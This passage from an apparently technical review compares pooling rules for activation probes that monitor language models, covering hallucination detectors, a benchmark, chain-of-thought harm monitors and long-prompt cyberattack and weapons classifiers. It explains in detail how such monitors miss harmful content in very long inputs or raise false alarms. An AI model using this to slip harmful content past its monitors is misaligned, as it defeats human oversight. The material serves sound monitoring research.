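| COCO | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

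The maximum had the highest F1 on all six datasets. On text, it beat the next best method by 9 to 12 points. A random token did about as well as the last token, which suggests that the end of the text had no special role for these concepts.

The maximum could have performed best even if most of the tokens in a marked span stood out. To rule this out, Goldberg and colleagues kept the maximum but varied the threshold so that a chosen fraction of all in-concept activations exceeded it. For most concepts, F1 peaked when this fraction was only 5–10% and fell when they lowered the threshold to include more. The usable share is much smaller than the 40% figure suggests because that figure allows 2% of background tokens to exceed the threshold. In a negative text of 400 tokens, that would be about eight tokens, and any one of them would be enough to produce a false alarm under the maximum. Avoiding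 these false alarms requires a higher threshold, which fewer in-concept tokens exceed.

A detector with the fraction fixed at 10% for every concept beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight datasets, and the confidence intervals overlapped on the eighth. The result therefore does not depend on carefully tuning the threshold. F1 also peaked at a small fraction for other kinds of concept direction, except those from sparse autoencoders, where the fraction made little difference. The researchers suggest that training already makes these autoencoders' scores sparse.

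A threshold that only 5–10% of in-concept tokens exceed is useful for detecting a concept but leaves most of its tokens unmarked. To localize concepts, Goldberg and colleagues therefore combined SuperActivators with attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributes to some quantity. That quantity is usually the average similarity between the token activations and the concept direction. They replaced the concept direction with the average activation of the SuperActivators in the same text or image, so that the quantity reflected how the concept appeared in that example.

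On COCO and PERSUADE, the new target matched or improved agreement with the marked regions for all nine attribution methods. It also did better when the researchers tested the maps by adding or removing the highlighted tokens and measuring the change in similarity. On the PERSUADE essays, the original target's F1 was low, between 0.25 and 0.40 depending on the method. The comparison used only examples that contained the concept and had at least one SuperActivator, so it did not measure how often the maps highlight something in examples without the concept.

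### Training on the highest-scoring tokens

Hallucination detection is a natural application for sparse pooling, because a wrong answer may differ from a correct one in a single name. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, treat each answer as a bag of tokens, with label 1 if it contains a hallucination. Their method, HaMI, trains a small two-layer network f to score each token's activation, in four steps:

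1. The network scores every token in a hallucinated answer and in a correct one.
2. In each answer, it selects the k highest-scoring tokens, where k is one tenth of the number of tokens, rounded down, plus one. An answer of 10 tokens has k = 2, and one of 100 tokens has k = 11.
3. It averages the selected scores in each answer, giving m⁺ for the hallucinated answer and m⁻ for the correct one.
4. Training reduces the loss 1 − |m⁺| + |m⁻|, plus a penalty (f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ₋₁))² on differences between neighbouring tokens.

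If the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.7 in the hallucinated answer and 0.3 and 0.1 in the correct one, the averages are 0.8 and 0.2 and the main loss is 0.4. Training raises the first two scores and lowers the other two. The tokens selected from the correct answer are the ones that most resemble a hallucination, so they are the most useful negative examples. The selection can change at every training step, whereas sAwMIL, the truth probe, selects its positive tokens once and then trains on them.

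HaMI can also use information from outside the answer. The researchers sample several answers to the same question and compute P, the share that mean the same thing as the answer being tested. They multiply each activation by 1 + P. This improves detection, but it requires generating extra answers and using another language model to compare them.

Niu and colleagues tested HaMI on four question-answering datasets and three models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. SAPLMA, an earlier detector that reads the last token, had an average AUROC of 0.803. HaMI averaged 0.826 without the extra samples and 0.851 with them, so token selection and repeated sampling contributed about equally to the gain over SAPLMA.

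In a more direct test, Niu and colleagues kept the sampling information and changed only which tokens they used. Using the top tokens beat using the last token in all four comparisons, by 0.007 to 0.030. The answers averaged only 10 to 17.5 tokens, so the last token was close to the evidence. The gain was smallest for the shortest answers, but four comparisons are too few to show a trend with length.

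### A different maximum for each feature

Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, looked for a detector that would match HaMI without the extra samples. Their network turns each token's activation into 256 learned, non-negative features. It keeps each feature's highest value across all tokens, and a linear layer scores the resulting 256 values. This is vector pooling, and it lets different features take their maxima at different tokens. For example, the score could combine one feature's response to an unlikely date with another's response to a hesitant phrase several sentences later.

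They support this design with a theorem about gradients, which concerns a positive response of T tokens. Its assumptions are:

1. For each feature, only some tokens are informative, and the feature is exactly zero at all the others.
2. No feature has more than s informative tokens.
3. At informative tokens, the feature's value and the size of its gradient lie between fixed positive limits.

The squared length of the gradient of the response's score is then at least on the order of (T/s)² times as large with max pooling as with mean pooling.

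Let u be the lowest possible value of a feature at an informative token and U the highest. The maximum over the tokens is at least u. The mean is a sum of at most s nonzero values, divided by T, so it is at most sU/T. The gradient for a final-layer weight equals the pooled value of its feature, so it is at least (T/s)(u/U) times as large under max pooling as under mean pooling. The first-layer gradients have the same relationship. Ignoring the constants, the ratio of the squared gradients is (T/s)². With 4 informative tokens out of 400, the gradient is about 100 times as long under max pooling, and its square is about 10,000 times as large.

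The theorem helps explain slow learning under mean pooling, but it leaves out a more basic problem, which is that background tokens in practice have varying scores of their own, and averaging mixes this variation with the signal. The theorem assumes that the features are zero at uninformative tokens, so averaging only makes the signal uniformly smaller, and larger weights can easily correct that. Fujikawa and Sato also trained with Adam, which adjusts its steps to the typical size of each gradient and should remove much of the difference. They note that the theorem compares gradients at the same weights and does not prove that max pooling trains faster.

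Their experiments compare max and mean pooling more directly, because the two versions have the same network and tuning budget. All figures in the table are AUROC, and the short-answer figures are averages over four datasets. LongFact consists of requests for long factual answers, here limited to 1,024 tokens.

| Detector | Short answers: 8B | 12B | 70B | LongFact: 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
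| Last-token probe | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.889 | 0.748 | 0.669 | 0.720 |
| HaMI without sampling | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.818 | 0.716 | 0.783 |
| HaMI with sampling | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.885 | 0.815 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Mean of features | 0.847 | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.851 | 0.728 | 0.742 |
| Maximum of features | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.900 | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.788 |

On short answers, the maximum beat the mean in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by about two points on average. However, SAPLMA did better than the maximum on biomedical questions with the 70B model (0.900 against 0.884). Once the activations were available, the maximum scored thousands of answers per second on one GPU, while HaMI with sampling scored fewer than one because of the extra generation.

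On LongFact, the maximum had the highest AUROC for all three models, both at this limit and at a shorter limit of 256 tokens. If dilution weakens the mean, the maximum's lead over it should grow as answers get longer. The lead grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points on the 12B model and from 2.8 to 4.6 on the 70B model, but shrank slightly on the 8B model, from 1.3 to 1.0.

The data limit what these comparisons can show about length. The prompts and the balance of labels also differed between the two length limits, and at the longer limit the training data contained only 69 hallucinated answers for the 12B model and 35 for the 70B model. A language model labeled the LongFact answers from its own knowledge, without reference answers, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

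Sparse selection alone does not explain the results either. HaMI without sampling selects the top 10% of tokens, yet it did worse than mean pooling on the short-answer averages for all three models and in four of the six LongFact comparisons. The maximum of features did better than both, which suggests that combining different features from different tokens also helped. Combining them makes localization harder, however, because the network scores only the whole response.

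### Two rules called max pooling

Fujikawa and Sato also tried pooling the model's raw activations before applying the network. Taking the maximum of each entry across the tokens then gave worse results than taking the mean in nine of the twelve short-answer comparisons, although it had given better results in all twelve when the network was applied first. For example, on trivia questions with the 70B model, the AUROC of max pooling was 0.937 with learned features and 0.880 with raw activations. The AUROC of mean pooling changed by no more than 0.002 in any comparison.

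A single entry in a raw activation usually has no clear meaning, so its maximum over a passage may occur at any token for reasons unrelated to the concept. A learned feature or a score along a concept direction combines the entries, so its maximum is more meaningful.

This difference affects how to interpret the broadest comparison of pooling rules on language models. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 rules on 17 concepts and three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B), using 37,693 passages of real text, most of them 300 to 500 tokens long. Some concepts describe the style of a whole passage, such as academic tone or bureaucratic language. Others depend on particular words, such as hedging ("may", "possibly") or contrast ("however"). Each rule reduces the raw activations to one vector per passage, and a linear method then classifies the vectors.

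The benchmark's "max" strategy takes the maximum of each raw entry. The benchmark includes no strategy that scores tokens first and then takes the maximum score. The table gives the AUROC of selected strategies, averaged over all concepts and models, and their average rank among the 19 strategies, where 1 is best.

| Strategy | AUROC | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical mean | 0.780 | 4.7 |
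| Mean of all tokens | 0.770 | 7.0 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.766 | 12.3 |
| Random token | 0.765 | 7.9 |
| Last token | 0.764 | 13.1 |
| Maximum of each entry | 0.748 | 11.6 |
| Mean of tokens in names | 0.738 | 12.4 |
| First token | 0.502 | 13.0 |

Using only the first token's activation could not do better than guessing, because that token is a fixed start marker and causal attention prevents it from receiving information from the passage. The hierarchical mean did best. It divides the passage into four chunks of equal length, averages the activations in each, and averages the four results.

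With equal chunks, however, this is the same as the ordinary mean, and in a passage of several hundred tokens the last chunk can only be slightly shorter than the others. The definition therefore hardly explains the difference of 0.010 between the two. It is safer to conclude that averaging over the whole passage did slightly better than reading its end. Changing how the direction was computed had a much larger effect. Replacing the difference in means with RepE, another published method, lowered the average AUROC by 0.147.

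Scores differed widely between concepts, which the overall averages don't show. Six concepts, including academic tone and bureaucratic language, were so easy that most strategies scored close to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC for academic tone was 0.997 with the last token and above 0.999 with the mean. When nearly every sentence contains evidence of a concept, most pooling rules will include some of it.

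Agarwal reports that pooling mattered most for concepts of medium difficulty, where the hierarchical mean beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 for each concept and model. The detailed results for Llama-3.1-8B do not show this consistent advantage. The last token did better on the sentiment of film reviews (0.934 against 0.898) and on conditional statements (0.693 against 0.492), and the two methods were nearly equal on frustration. Excluding conditional statements would raise the hierarchical mean's average lead on this model from 0.003 to about 0.016, so one concept can strongly affect the ranking.

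If most tokens carry evidence of a concept, one token chosen at random should detect it nearly as well as an average over all of them, so a random token is a useful test of how widely the evidence is spread. In Goldberg and colleagues' experiments, the random token did far worse than the maximum. In Agarwal's, it nearly matched the mean, including on concepts other than style. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC for the sentiment of film reviews was 0.877 with a random token and 0.878 with the mean. A single random token is unlikely to contain that much information about a review's sentiment, so the random-token row may not measure detection from just one token.

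The best rule can vary even among similar concepts in the same kind of text. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the last token worked best for environmental topics, while the maximum of each raw entry across tokens worked best for social and governance topics. These texts were single sentences, so pooling raw entries may have hurt less than it would in passages of several hundred tokens.

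### Missing information or diluted information

All the strategies did badly on five of Agarwal's concepts: causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality and density of negation. Agarwal concludes that the models do not represent these concepts in a usable form at the layers tested, and that no pooling rule would help much. Dilution could also explain the poor results. A 400-token passage may contain only a few words such as "because" or "however", and their activations make up about 1% of the average.

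To test whether information about a concept is missing from the activations or lost in pooling, Agarwal used the reference method Input×Gradient. It estimates each token's importance from the model's gradients and uses these estimates as weights when averaging the activations. If this method does much better than ordinary pooling on a concept, the information must be present and ordinary pooling must be losing it. The gaps were largest for deference, toxicity and frustration, so better pooling could probably improve detection of these concepts.

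A low score for the reference is much less informative. It shows only that one set of weights failed. The method still reduces each passage to a single weighted average, which dilutes the activations of words such as "because" if the weights do not favour them. Agarwal also tried a more flexible classifier and found no improvement on these concepts, but its input activations had already been averaged.

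Other evidence makes it unlikely that the information is missing altogether. A reader could recognize most of the positive passages from their marker words, because Agarwal created the negatives by removing or replacing those words. The recurrent network in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling* learned to find expressions of uncertainty fairly well from sentence labels alone. Training a probe on the activations of the marker words would be a more decisive test. If that probe succeeded at the same layer, the information would be present but diluted. If it failed, Agarwal's explanation would be much stronger.

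The scores also point to a problem with the test. The averages for causation, hedging, contrast and legal formality were between 0.389 and 0.412, although Agarwal describes the scores as near chance. Given the size of the dataset, these averages are too far below 0.5 to be random variation, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.39 would reach 0.61 if its scores were reversed. Missing information or extreme dilution should give a score of about 0.5.

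The way the negatives were made could explain the low scores. Each negative is a rewritten passage that is almost identical to the original but has the opposite label. The evaluation repeatedly trains the probe on four fifths of the passages and tests it on the rest. Unless both versions of a passage stay in the same fifth, the probe may train on one and be tested on the other. A probe that cannot detect the few changed words will then tend to give the test passage the label it learned for the other version, which is wrong. This could happen whether the information is missing or diluted, so the low scores don't show which is the case.

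### Signs of harm in a model's reasoning

The last example concerns much longer sequences. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, tried to predict from the activations during this stage whether the final answer would be harmful. Reading the chain of thought is not a fully reliable way to predict this, because in 3–12% of their cases, depending on the model and dataset, the reasoning and the answer differed in whether they were harmful.

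Like Fujikawa and Sato, they computed learned features for each token before pooling. They compared the last token, the mean and the maximum on seven models, using four kinds of training data, and combined the predictions from several layers. The average AUROC over the 28 combinations of model and training data, on a 0–100 scale, was 72.0 for the last token, 91.3 for the mean and 92.5 for the maximum.

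| Training data | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled texts inside a question about harm | 70.5 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| The same, using responses only | 53.3 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| Labelled texts as ordinary messages | 78.7 | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| The model's own reasoning | 85.5 | 95.4 | 96.0 |

The last token did worse than both pooled versions in every combination, but its average is low partly because of poor transfer. In the first three rows, the probe was trained on one kind of text and tested on another, in which the last token follows a different context. When the probe was trained on the model's own reasoning, the last token's gap to the maximum fell to about 10 points.

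Max pooling beat mean pooling in 18 of the 28 combinations and lost in the other 10. Its largest losses were on the two Gemma-4 models with the first kind of training data, where it scored 86.2 and 81.7 against mean pooling's 95.3 and 90.3. Its largest win was on Qwen3-14B with responses as training data, where it scored 94.8 against 81.4. With the model's own reasoning as training data, max pooling lost four times, each by 0.2 points or less. The gaps between the two pooling rules were therefore largest when the training and test texts were of different kinds.

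This may be because a single unfamiliar token can produce an extreme feature value and determine the maximum, while the mean depends less on any one token. The small difference on familiar text also fits the third row of the table at the start of this section, where witnesses are common and strong. A harmful request may come up repeatedly while the model reasons about it.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also preferred the maximum because they wanted to follow the prediction as the model wrote. At each token, they took the highest value each feature had reached so far and computed a new probability. They call the resulting series a probe trajectory. When they used only the latest token, the probability changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. A running mean was smooth but responded less and less as the text grew. The running maximum was stable and separated harmful from harmless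 answers more widely, with median probabilities of 0.80 and 0.005 respectively.

They then trained a second classifier on summaries of each trajectory, such as its average, its trend, its peaks and how it changed when the reasoning began. The second classifier helped most when the original probe had transferred badly to a new dataset. For Qwen3-14B, a probe trained on the WildGuardMix safety dataset scored 72.6 on another dataset, Aegis. The trajectory classifier raised this to 81.0 when trained on WildGuardMix and to 89.4 when trained on Aegis.

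The largest improvement was on the 12B Gemma-4 model, from 30.7 to 93.3. The original probe ranked most pairs of answers the wrong way round, so reversing its scores alone would have given 69.3. The remaining 24 points came from training on the new dataset and from the other information in the trajectory.

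## Long inputs: dilution and false alarms

Developers usually train probes on short texts, but a deployed probe may process a whole codebase or a conversation of many thousands of tokens. Length changes the pooled score even when the probe's weights and the relevant evidence stay the same. Averaging over more tokens dilutes the signal from a short relevant passage, while taking the maximum gives every extra token a chance to cause a false alarm.

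### Two opposite failures

Suppose that 20 tokens express a concept and score 5, all other tokens score −1, and the detector flags any text with a mean score above 0. A text of 100 tokens has a mean of 0.20, so the detector flags it. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the other 9,980 pull the mean down to −0.99, almost the same as the −1 of a text without the concept.

| Rule | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
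|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | −0.88 | −0.99 |
| Mean of the top 10% | 5.00 | 0.20 | −0.88 |
| Log-sum-exp, r = 1 | 3.40 | 1.20 | −0.41 |
| Maximum | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The mean of the top 10% also becomes diluted, because it includes more tokens as the text gets longer. Using a fixed number of tokens, such as the top 10, would avoid this.

The maximum keeps its score of 5 at any length, but it is vulnerable to false alarms. If each ordinary token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above the threshold and tokens are independent, the chance that at least one of n tokens does so is

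1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

With max pooling, a single high-scoring token can cause a false alarm. If each token independently has a 0.01% chance of a false high score, the chance of at least one is about 1% for 100 tokens and 63% for 10,000. Noisy-OR can cause a false alarm even when no token scores high. If every token has a probability of 0.01, the pooled probability is 0.05 for 5 tokens and 0.99 for 500.

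Tokens in real text are not independent, so the maximum is usually less prone to false alarms than the formula implies. If false alarms come in runs of ten tokens, the same per-token rate produces one run per 100,000 tokens on average, and the false-alarm rate for a 10,000-token text falls from 63% to about 10%. False alarms may also be concentrated in certain texts, such as a security manual that causes one on every page, while a novel of any length might cause none. Noisy-OR does not benefit, because it counts every token in a run separately.

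A threshold chosen on short texts can be wrong for long ones in either direction. If the detector averages token scores, long positive texts score lower than short ones, so it misses them. If it takes the maximum, long negative texts score higher, so it flags too many. Keeping false alarms at 1% for 10,000 independent tokens requires a per-token rate of about 1 in a million. If ordinary scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold must be 4.8 standard deviations above their average, compared with 3.7 for 100 tokens. The detector would then miss a token that expresses the concept but scores only 4 standard deviations above the average.

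Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, tested dilution on long documents cut to 2,048 tokens, half of which had text with personal information inserted. A small neural network that read the average of the activations classified 72 of 100 test documents correctly. MultiMax, a probe based on maxima, classified all 100 correctly. The two probes read different layers of the model, so the difference in pooling may not explain the whole gap.

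### Rules between the mean and the maximum

Several rules average the probe scores over each short stretch of text and then take the maximum of those averages. Averaging reduces the effect of isolated errors, and taking the maximum prevents the rest of the text from diluting the evidence. Each rule assumes something about how closely the evidence is packed.

The exponential moving average comes from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. It updates a running value E at each token:

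Eₜ = α sₜ + (1 − α) Eₜ₋₁

The running value starts at 0, and the text's score is the highest value it reaches. With α = 0.5, the latest token has half the weight and the latest four together have 94%, so the rule relies on the evidence spanning at least a few consecutive tokens. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues averaged token probabilities, but the same formula works for scores before the sigmoid.

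They trained the probe with mean pooling and used the moving average only at test time. On prompts seeking information about biological weapons, the probe with mean pooling did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, which took about 0.6% as much compute to run as the main model. With the moving average, the same probe performed between classifiers that took 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model.

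The maximum of rolling means gives every token in a window of T tokens equal weight:

max over t of (1/T)(sₜ + sₜ₊₁ + ... + sₜ₊T₋₁)

It works best when the evidence fills a whole window. The next table compares these rules on a 10,000-token text, where tokens with evidence again score 5 and the rest score −1.

| Rule | 20 tokens in a row | Four distant runs of 5 | One token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.99 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
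| Maximum of 40-token means | 2.00 | −0.25 | −0.85 |
| Maximum of 10-token means | 5.00 | 2.00 | −0.40 |
| Moving average (α = 0.5), then maximum | 5.00 | 4.81 | 2.00 |
| Maximum | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

A longer window protects better against a single spurious token but misses evidence that comes in short bursts. If 20 tokens of evidence were scattered far apart, every rule except the mean would give the text the same score as a text with one spurious token, because no window would contain more than one of the 20.

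MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues developed for Gemini, makes no assumption about contiguity. A small network first turns each activation xⱼ into a vector yⱼ of learned features. Each of H heads then scores every token with its own value vector vₕ and keeps the highest score, and the probe adds up the results:

S = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

The heads' maxima can come from different parts of the text, as in Fujikawa and Sato's hallucination detector, which also did well on long answers. Each head can also respond to a spurious token, so adding heads can add false alarms.

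The rolling-window attention probe, also by Kramár and colleagues, computes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and takes the maximum over windows. For a window ending at token t, with query scores uⱼ and value scores sⱼ, the average is

Σ exp(uⱼ) sⱼ / Σ exp(uⱼ), for j from t − 9 to t

Suppose one token has a value score of 5, all the others have value scores of −1, and the first token's query score is 4 higher than theirs. In a window of 10 tokens, this token gets 86% of the weight and the weighted average is 4.15. In an ordinary attention probe reading 10,000 tokens, it gets about 0.5% of the weight and the average is −0.97. The rolling-window rule therefore requires the evidence to fit within 10 tokens, but not to fill them.

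Other detectors require evidence from more than one place. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) attributes many false alarms to isolated keywords in harmless conversations. Its probe combines the K windows that most strongly support a harmful label, so one high-scoring window is not enough. The paper reports a 35.55% improvement over strong baselines in the share of harmful exchanges detected at a 1% false-positive rate. This approach suits harmful intent that recurs through a conversation, but it would be poorly suited to detecting a single fabricated date.

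Another option is to require two consecutive tokens above the threshold. If tokens were independent and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, this would reduce the chance of a false alarm in a 10,000-token text from 63% to about 0.01%. In real text, false alarms on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, so the benefit is smaller, and waiting for the second token can delay detection. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) compares the detector Qwen3Guard-Stream, which uses this rule, with ToRA, which needs only one token above the threshold. When both were limited to 1% false alarms, they detected similar shares of unsafe responses, but the median delay was 17 tokens for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 8.3 for ToRA. According to the paper, the decision rules may account for part of the difference.

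### Short training prompts and very long test prompts

Kramár and colleagues compared many of these rules on requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and a few multi-turn conversations, and chose each probe's threshold on other short prompts. Each long test prompt combined several code repositories with either an ordinary coding request or a harmful request. The prompts with ordinary requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

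The table gives error rates for some of the classifiers. False alarms are the share of ordinary prompts flagged, and misses are the share of harmful requests not flagged. The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets, which also include multi-turn conversations, harmless security questions and disguised requests.

| Classifier | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Misses, short | Misses, long | Overall error |
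|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% | 38.14% |
| Rolling-window attention | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
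| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |

On long prompts, the mean probe missed nearly every harmful request, while MultiMax with 20 heads missed none but flagged 82% of ordinary prompts. On short prompts, all the probes had false-alarm rates of about 1% or less, so a test on short prompts alone would not have revealed the false alarms.

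On long prompts, the moving average nearly eliminated the mean probe's misses but raised the false alarm rate from 0.5% to 13.55%. It also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 8% for the mean. With α = 0.5, a few consecutive words about hacking can determine the result.

In Kramár and colleagues' tests on long prompts, the attention probe had no false alarms but missed 88% of the harmful requests. Dilution would produce this result, which is the opposite of their claim that softmax weighting makes attention probes flag too many long texts. In a text of 900,000 tokens, a token's query score must exceed all the others by about 13.7 to get half the weight, and training on short prompts does little to produce a gap that large.

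Training an attention probe on long prompts reduced misses from 88% to 1.3%, with false alarms at 1.2%. But the training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for texts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory and the researchers had to load them in pieces. Rolling-window attention achieved a similar overall error without long training examples.

The team also used AlphaEvolve to search through about 2,500 probe designs. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on those that score well. An early result was a version of MultiMax that learned how much weight to give each head. The final design used both the highest and the lowest value of each feature across the text and had an overall error of 2.53%. The team trained its weights on short data, but the search scored candidate designs partly on long prompts, so the comparison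 with probes designed without such feedback is not entirely fair.

### How much the ranking depends on weights and random seeds

The overall error counts a false alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as a miss rate because real attacks are rare, which is why the mean probe scored much better than MultiMax with 20 heads despite missing almost all long attacks. In another analysis, the researchers counted false alarms on ordinary prompts 50 times as heavily as misses. The plain attention probe then ranked third, although it missed 92% of harmful requests in long prompts. A developer who cares about long inputs should therefore check the error rates on those inputs separately.

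Random initialization also affected the results. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. Compared with the median seed, this reduced test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, but the median reduction was 0.3 points. The choice of architecture mattered more, since the best architecture and the linear mean probe differed by about 4 points at their median seeds.

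For some versions of MultiMax, test error varied widely between seeds. For one architecture, it was 7.6% with the median seed, 4.5% with the seed chosen on validation data and 2.2% with the seed that did best on the test data. The validation data contained no long prompts, so the choice could not directly favour a seed that worked well on them. A better mix of validation data might close some of the gap between the chosen seed and the best one.

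The differences between the leading probes were too small to establish a winner. Across resampled seeds, rolling-window attention beat the AlphaEvolve design 51% of the time. But it beat the plain attention probe more than 99% of the time, so the advantage of handling long inputs was much more reliable than the ranking among the best designs.

This advantage may disappear when training and test texts are alike. On 12 public classification datasets and a different model, Gemma-2 9B, the attention probe and the AlphaEvolve designs both had a median AUROC of 0.975. Attention probes with MultiMax pooling scored 0.969, so avoiding dilution brought no benefit there.

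### When the whole conversation matters

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, reached a more favourable conclusion about averaging. They wanted to detect conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's response could have serious consequences. They trained probes on synthetic conversations, using one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, and tested them on six other datasets with texts of up to 4,000 tokens.

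They compared the mean, the maximum, the last token, the maximum of 40-token rolling means, an attention probe and a softmax probe. The softmax probe has only one learned vector and gives each token a weight proportional to exp(s/φ), where s is the token's score and φ is a temperature. They set φ to 5, which keeps the rule fairly close to the mean. In the example of 20 high-scoring tokens among 10,000, the softmax probe gives −0.96.

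Attention, softmax and the mean had the highest AUROCs, which differed only slightly. The last token consistently did badly. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means came close to the top three only on MTS, a dataset of doctor-patient conversations. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a few specific words may identify the high-stakes conversations in MTS, whereas on the other datasets the probe needs context from the whole conversation.

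Single words could cause errors even in the attention probe. It classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed "emergency". A rule that depends on the highest-scoring token would be even more vulnerable to such words.

These results are compatible with those for Gemini. The relevant evidence was more widely spread, and the longest texts had less than 1% as many tokens as Gemini's average long prompt. McKenzie and colleagues also compared pooling rules by AUROC, which does not test whether a threshold chosen on short texts works on long ones. If every text in a dataset is long, lowering all the scores by the same amount leaves the AUROC unchanged.

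The mean probe did best with small training sets, while the attention and softmax probes needed more examples to reach their best performance. All the probes were weaker under strict limits on false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model classifier.

### Training a probe to decide before the text ends

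A detector that monitors a model's response must decide at every token, before it has seen the rest. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a probe, developed at Anthropic to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each training label covered a whole exchange, including any harmless part before the harmful content. If harmful and harmless exchanges begin with the same text equally often, broadcast labelling pushes the predicted probability of harm towards 0.5 throughout that text.

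Cunningham, Wei and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They first replaced each token's score with z̄ₜ, the average score of that token and the 15 before it, so that a single spike had less effect. They then multiplied the loss at each position by a weight:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ is 1. The loss for the exchange is the sum of wₜℓₜ, where ℓₜ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss at position t. Positions that the probe scores as harmful get the most weight, whatever the label.

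Without the smoothing, each token's weight at τ = 1 is proportional to p/(1 − p). For "She was furious about it", with the same probabilities as before, "furious" gets 92% of the weight. If the label is positive, the loss is 0.40, compared with 2.16 for broadcast labelling. If the label is negative, the loss is 1.49, compared with 0.38. Unlike the soft minimum of token losses, this weighting suits both labels, because a text labelled positive should have at least one high-scoring token and a text labelled negative should have none.

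The weighting lets the probe give a low probability to the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange with little penalty. A position with a score of −5 has less than 0.01% of the weight of a position with a score of 5. Length still matters, because many small weights can add up. If 20 positions score 5 and 9,980 score −1, the relevant 20 get only 45% of the weight. If the others score −5, the share rises to 98%.

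During use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. The detector triggers as soon as this moving average crosses the threshold. The decision for a whole response therefore depends on the highest value the average reaches, so a longer response still has more chances to cause a false alarm.

The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They then measured how many harmful exchanges it missed among about 7,000 test exchanges, each cut to at most 20,000 tokens. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and using both worked best. The best window was about 16 tokens, and the detectors missed more harmful exchanges when it was much shorter or much longer.

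Another version used the highest probability so far as the prediction at each position. This resembles how the detector operates, but it performed worse than the weighted loss. The researchers point out that its gradients pass only through the highest-scoring position, a problem it shares with max pooling. Gradually switching from ordinary token probabilities to the running maximum also performed worse than the weighted loss.

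### Combining probes with larger classifiers

More false alarms are acceptable in a cascade, where the probe only decides which texts a more accurate and expensive classifier should check. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds, so the probe decided clear cases and passed those in between to a language model. Their best combination of the rolling-window attention probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower measured error than either alone. It passed on 8% of prompts according to the paper's main results, but about 3% according to an appendix. Cascades could improve on Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of its cost, but the uncertainty in the error rates was large.

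McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the language model the texts whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two scores. One cascade matched a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter classifier while using that classifier on only 40% of texts. Combining scores helped even when the language model was less accurate than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes.

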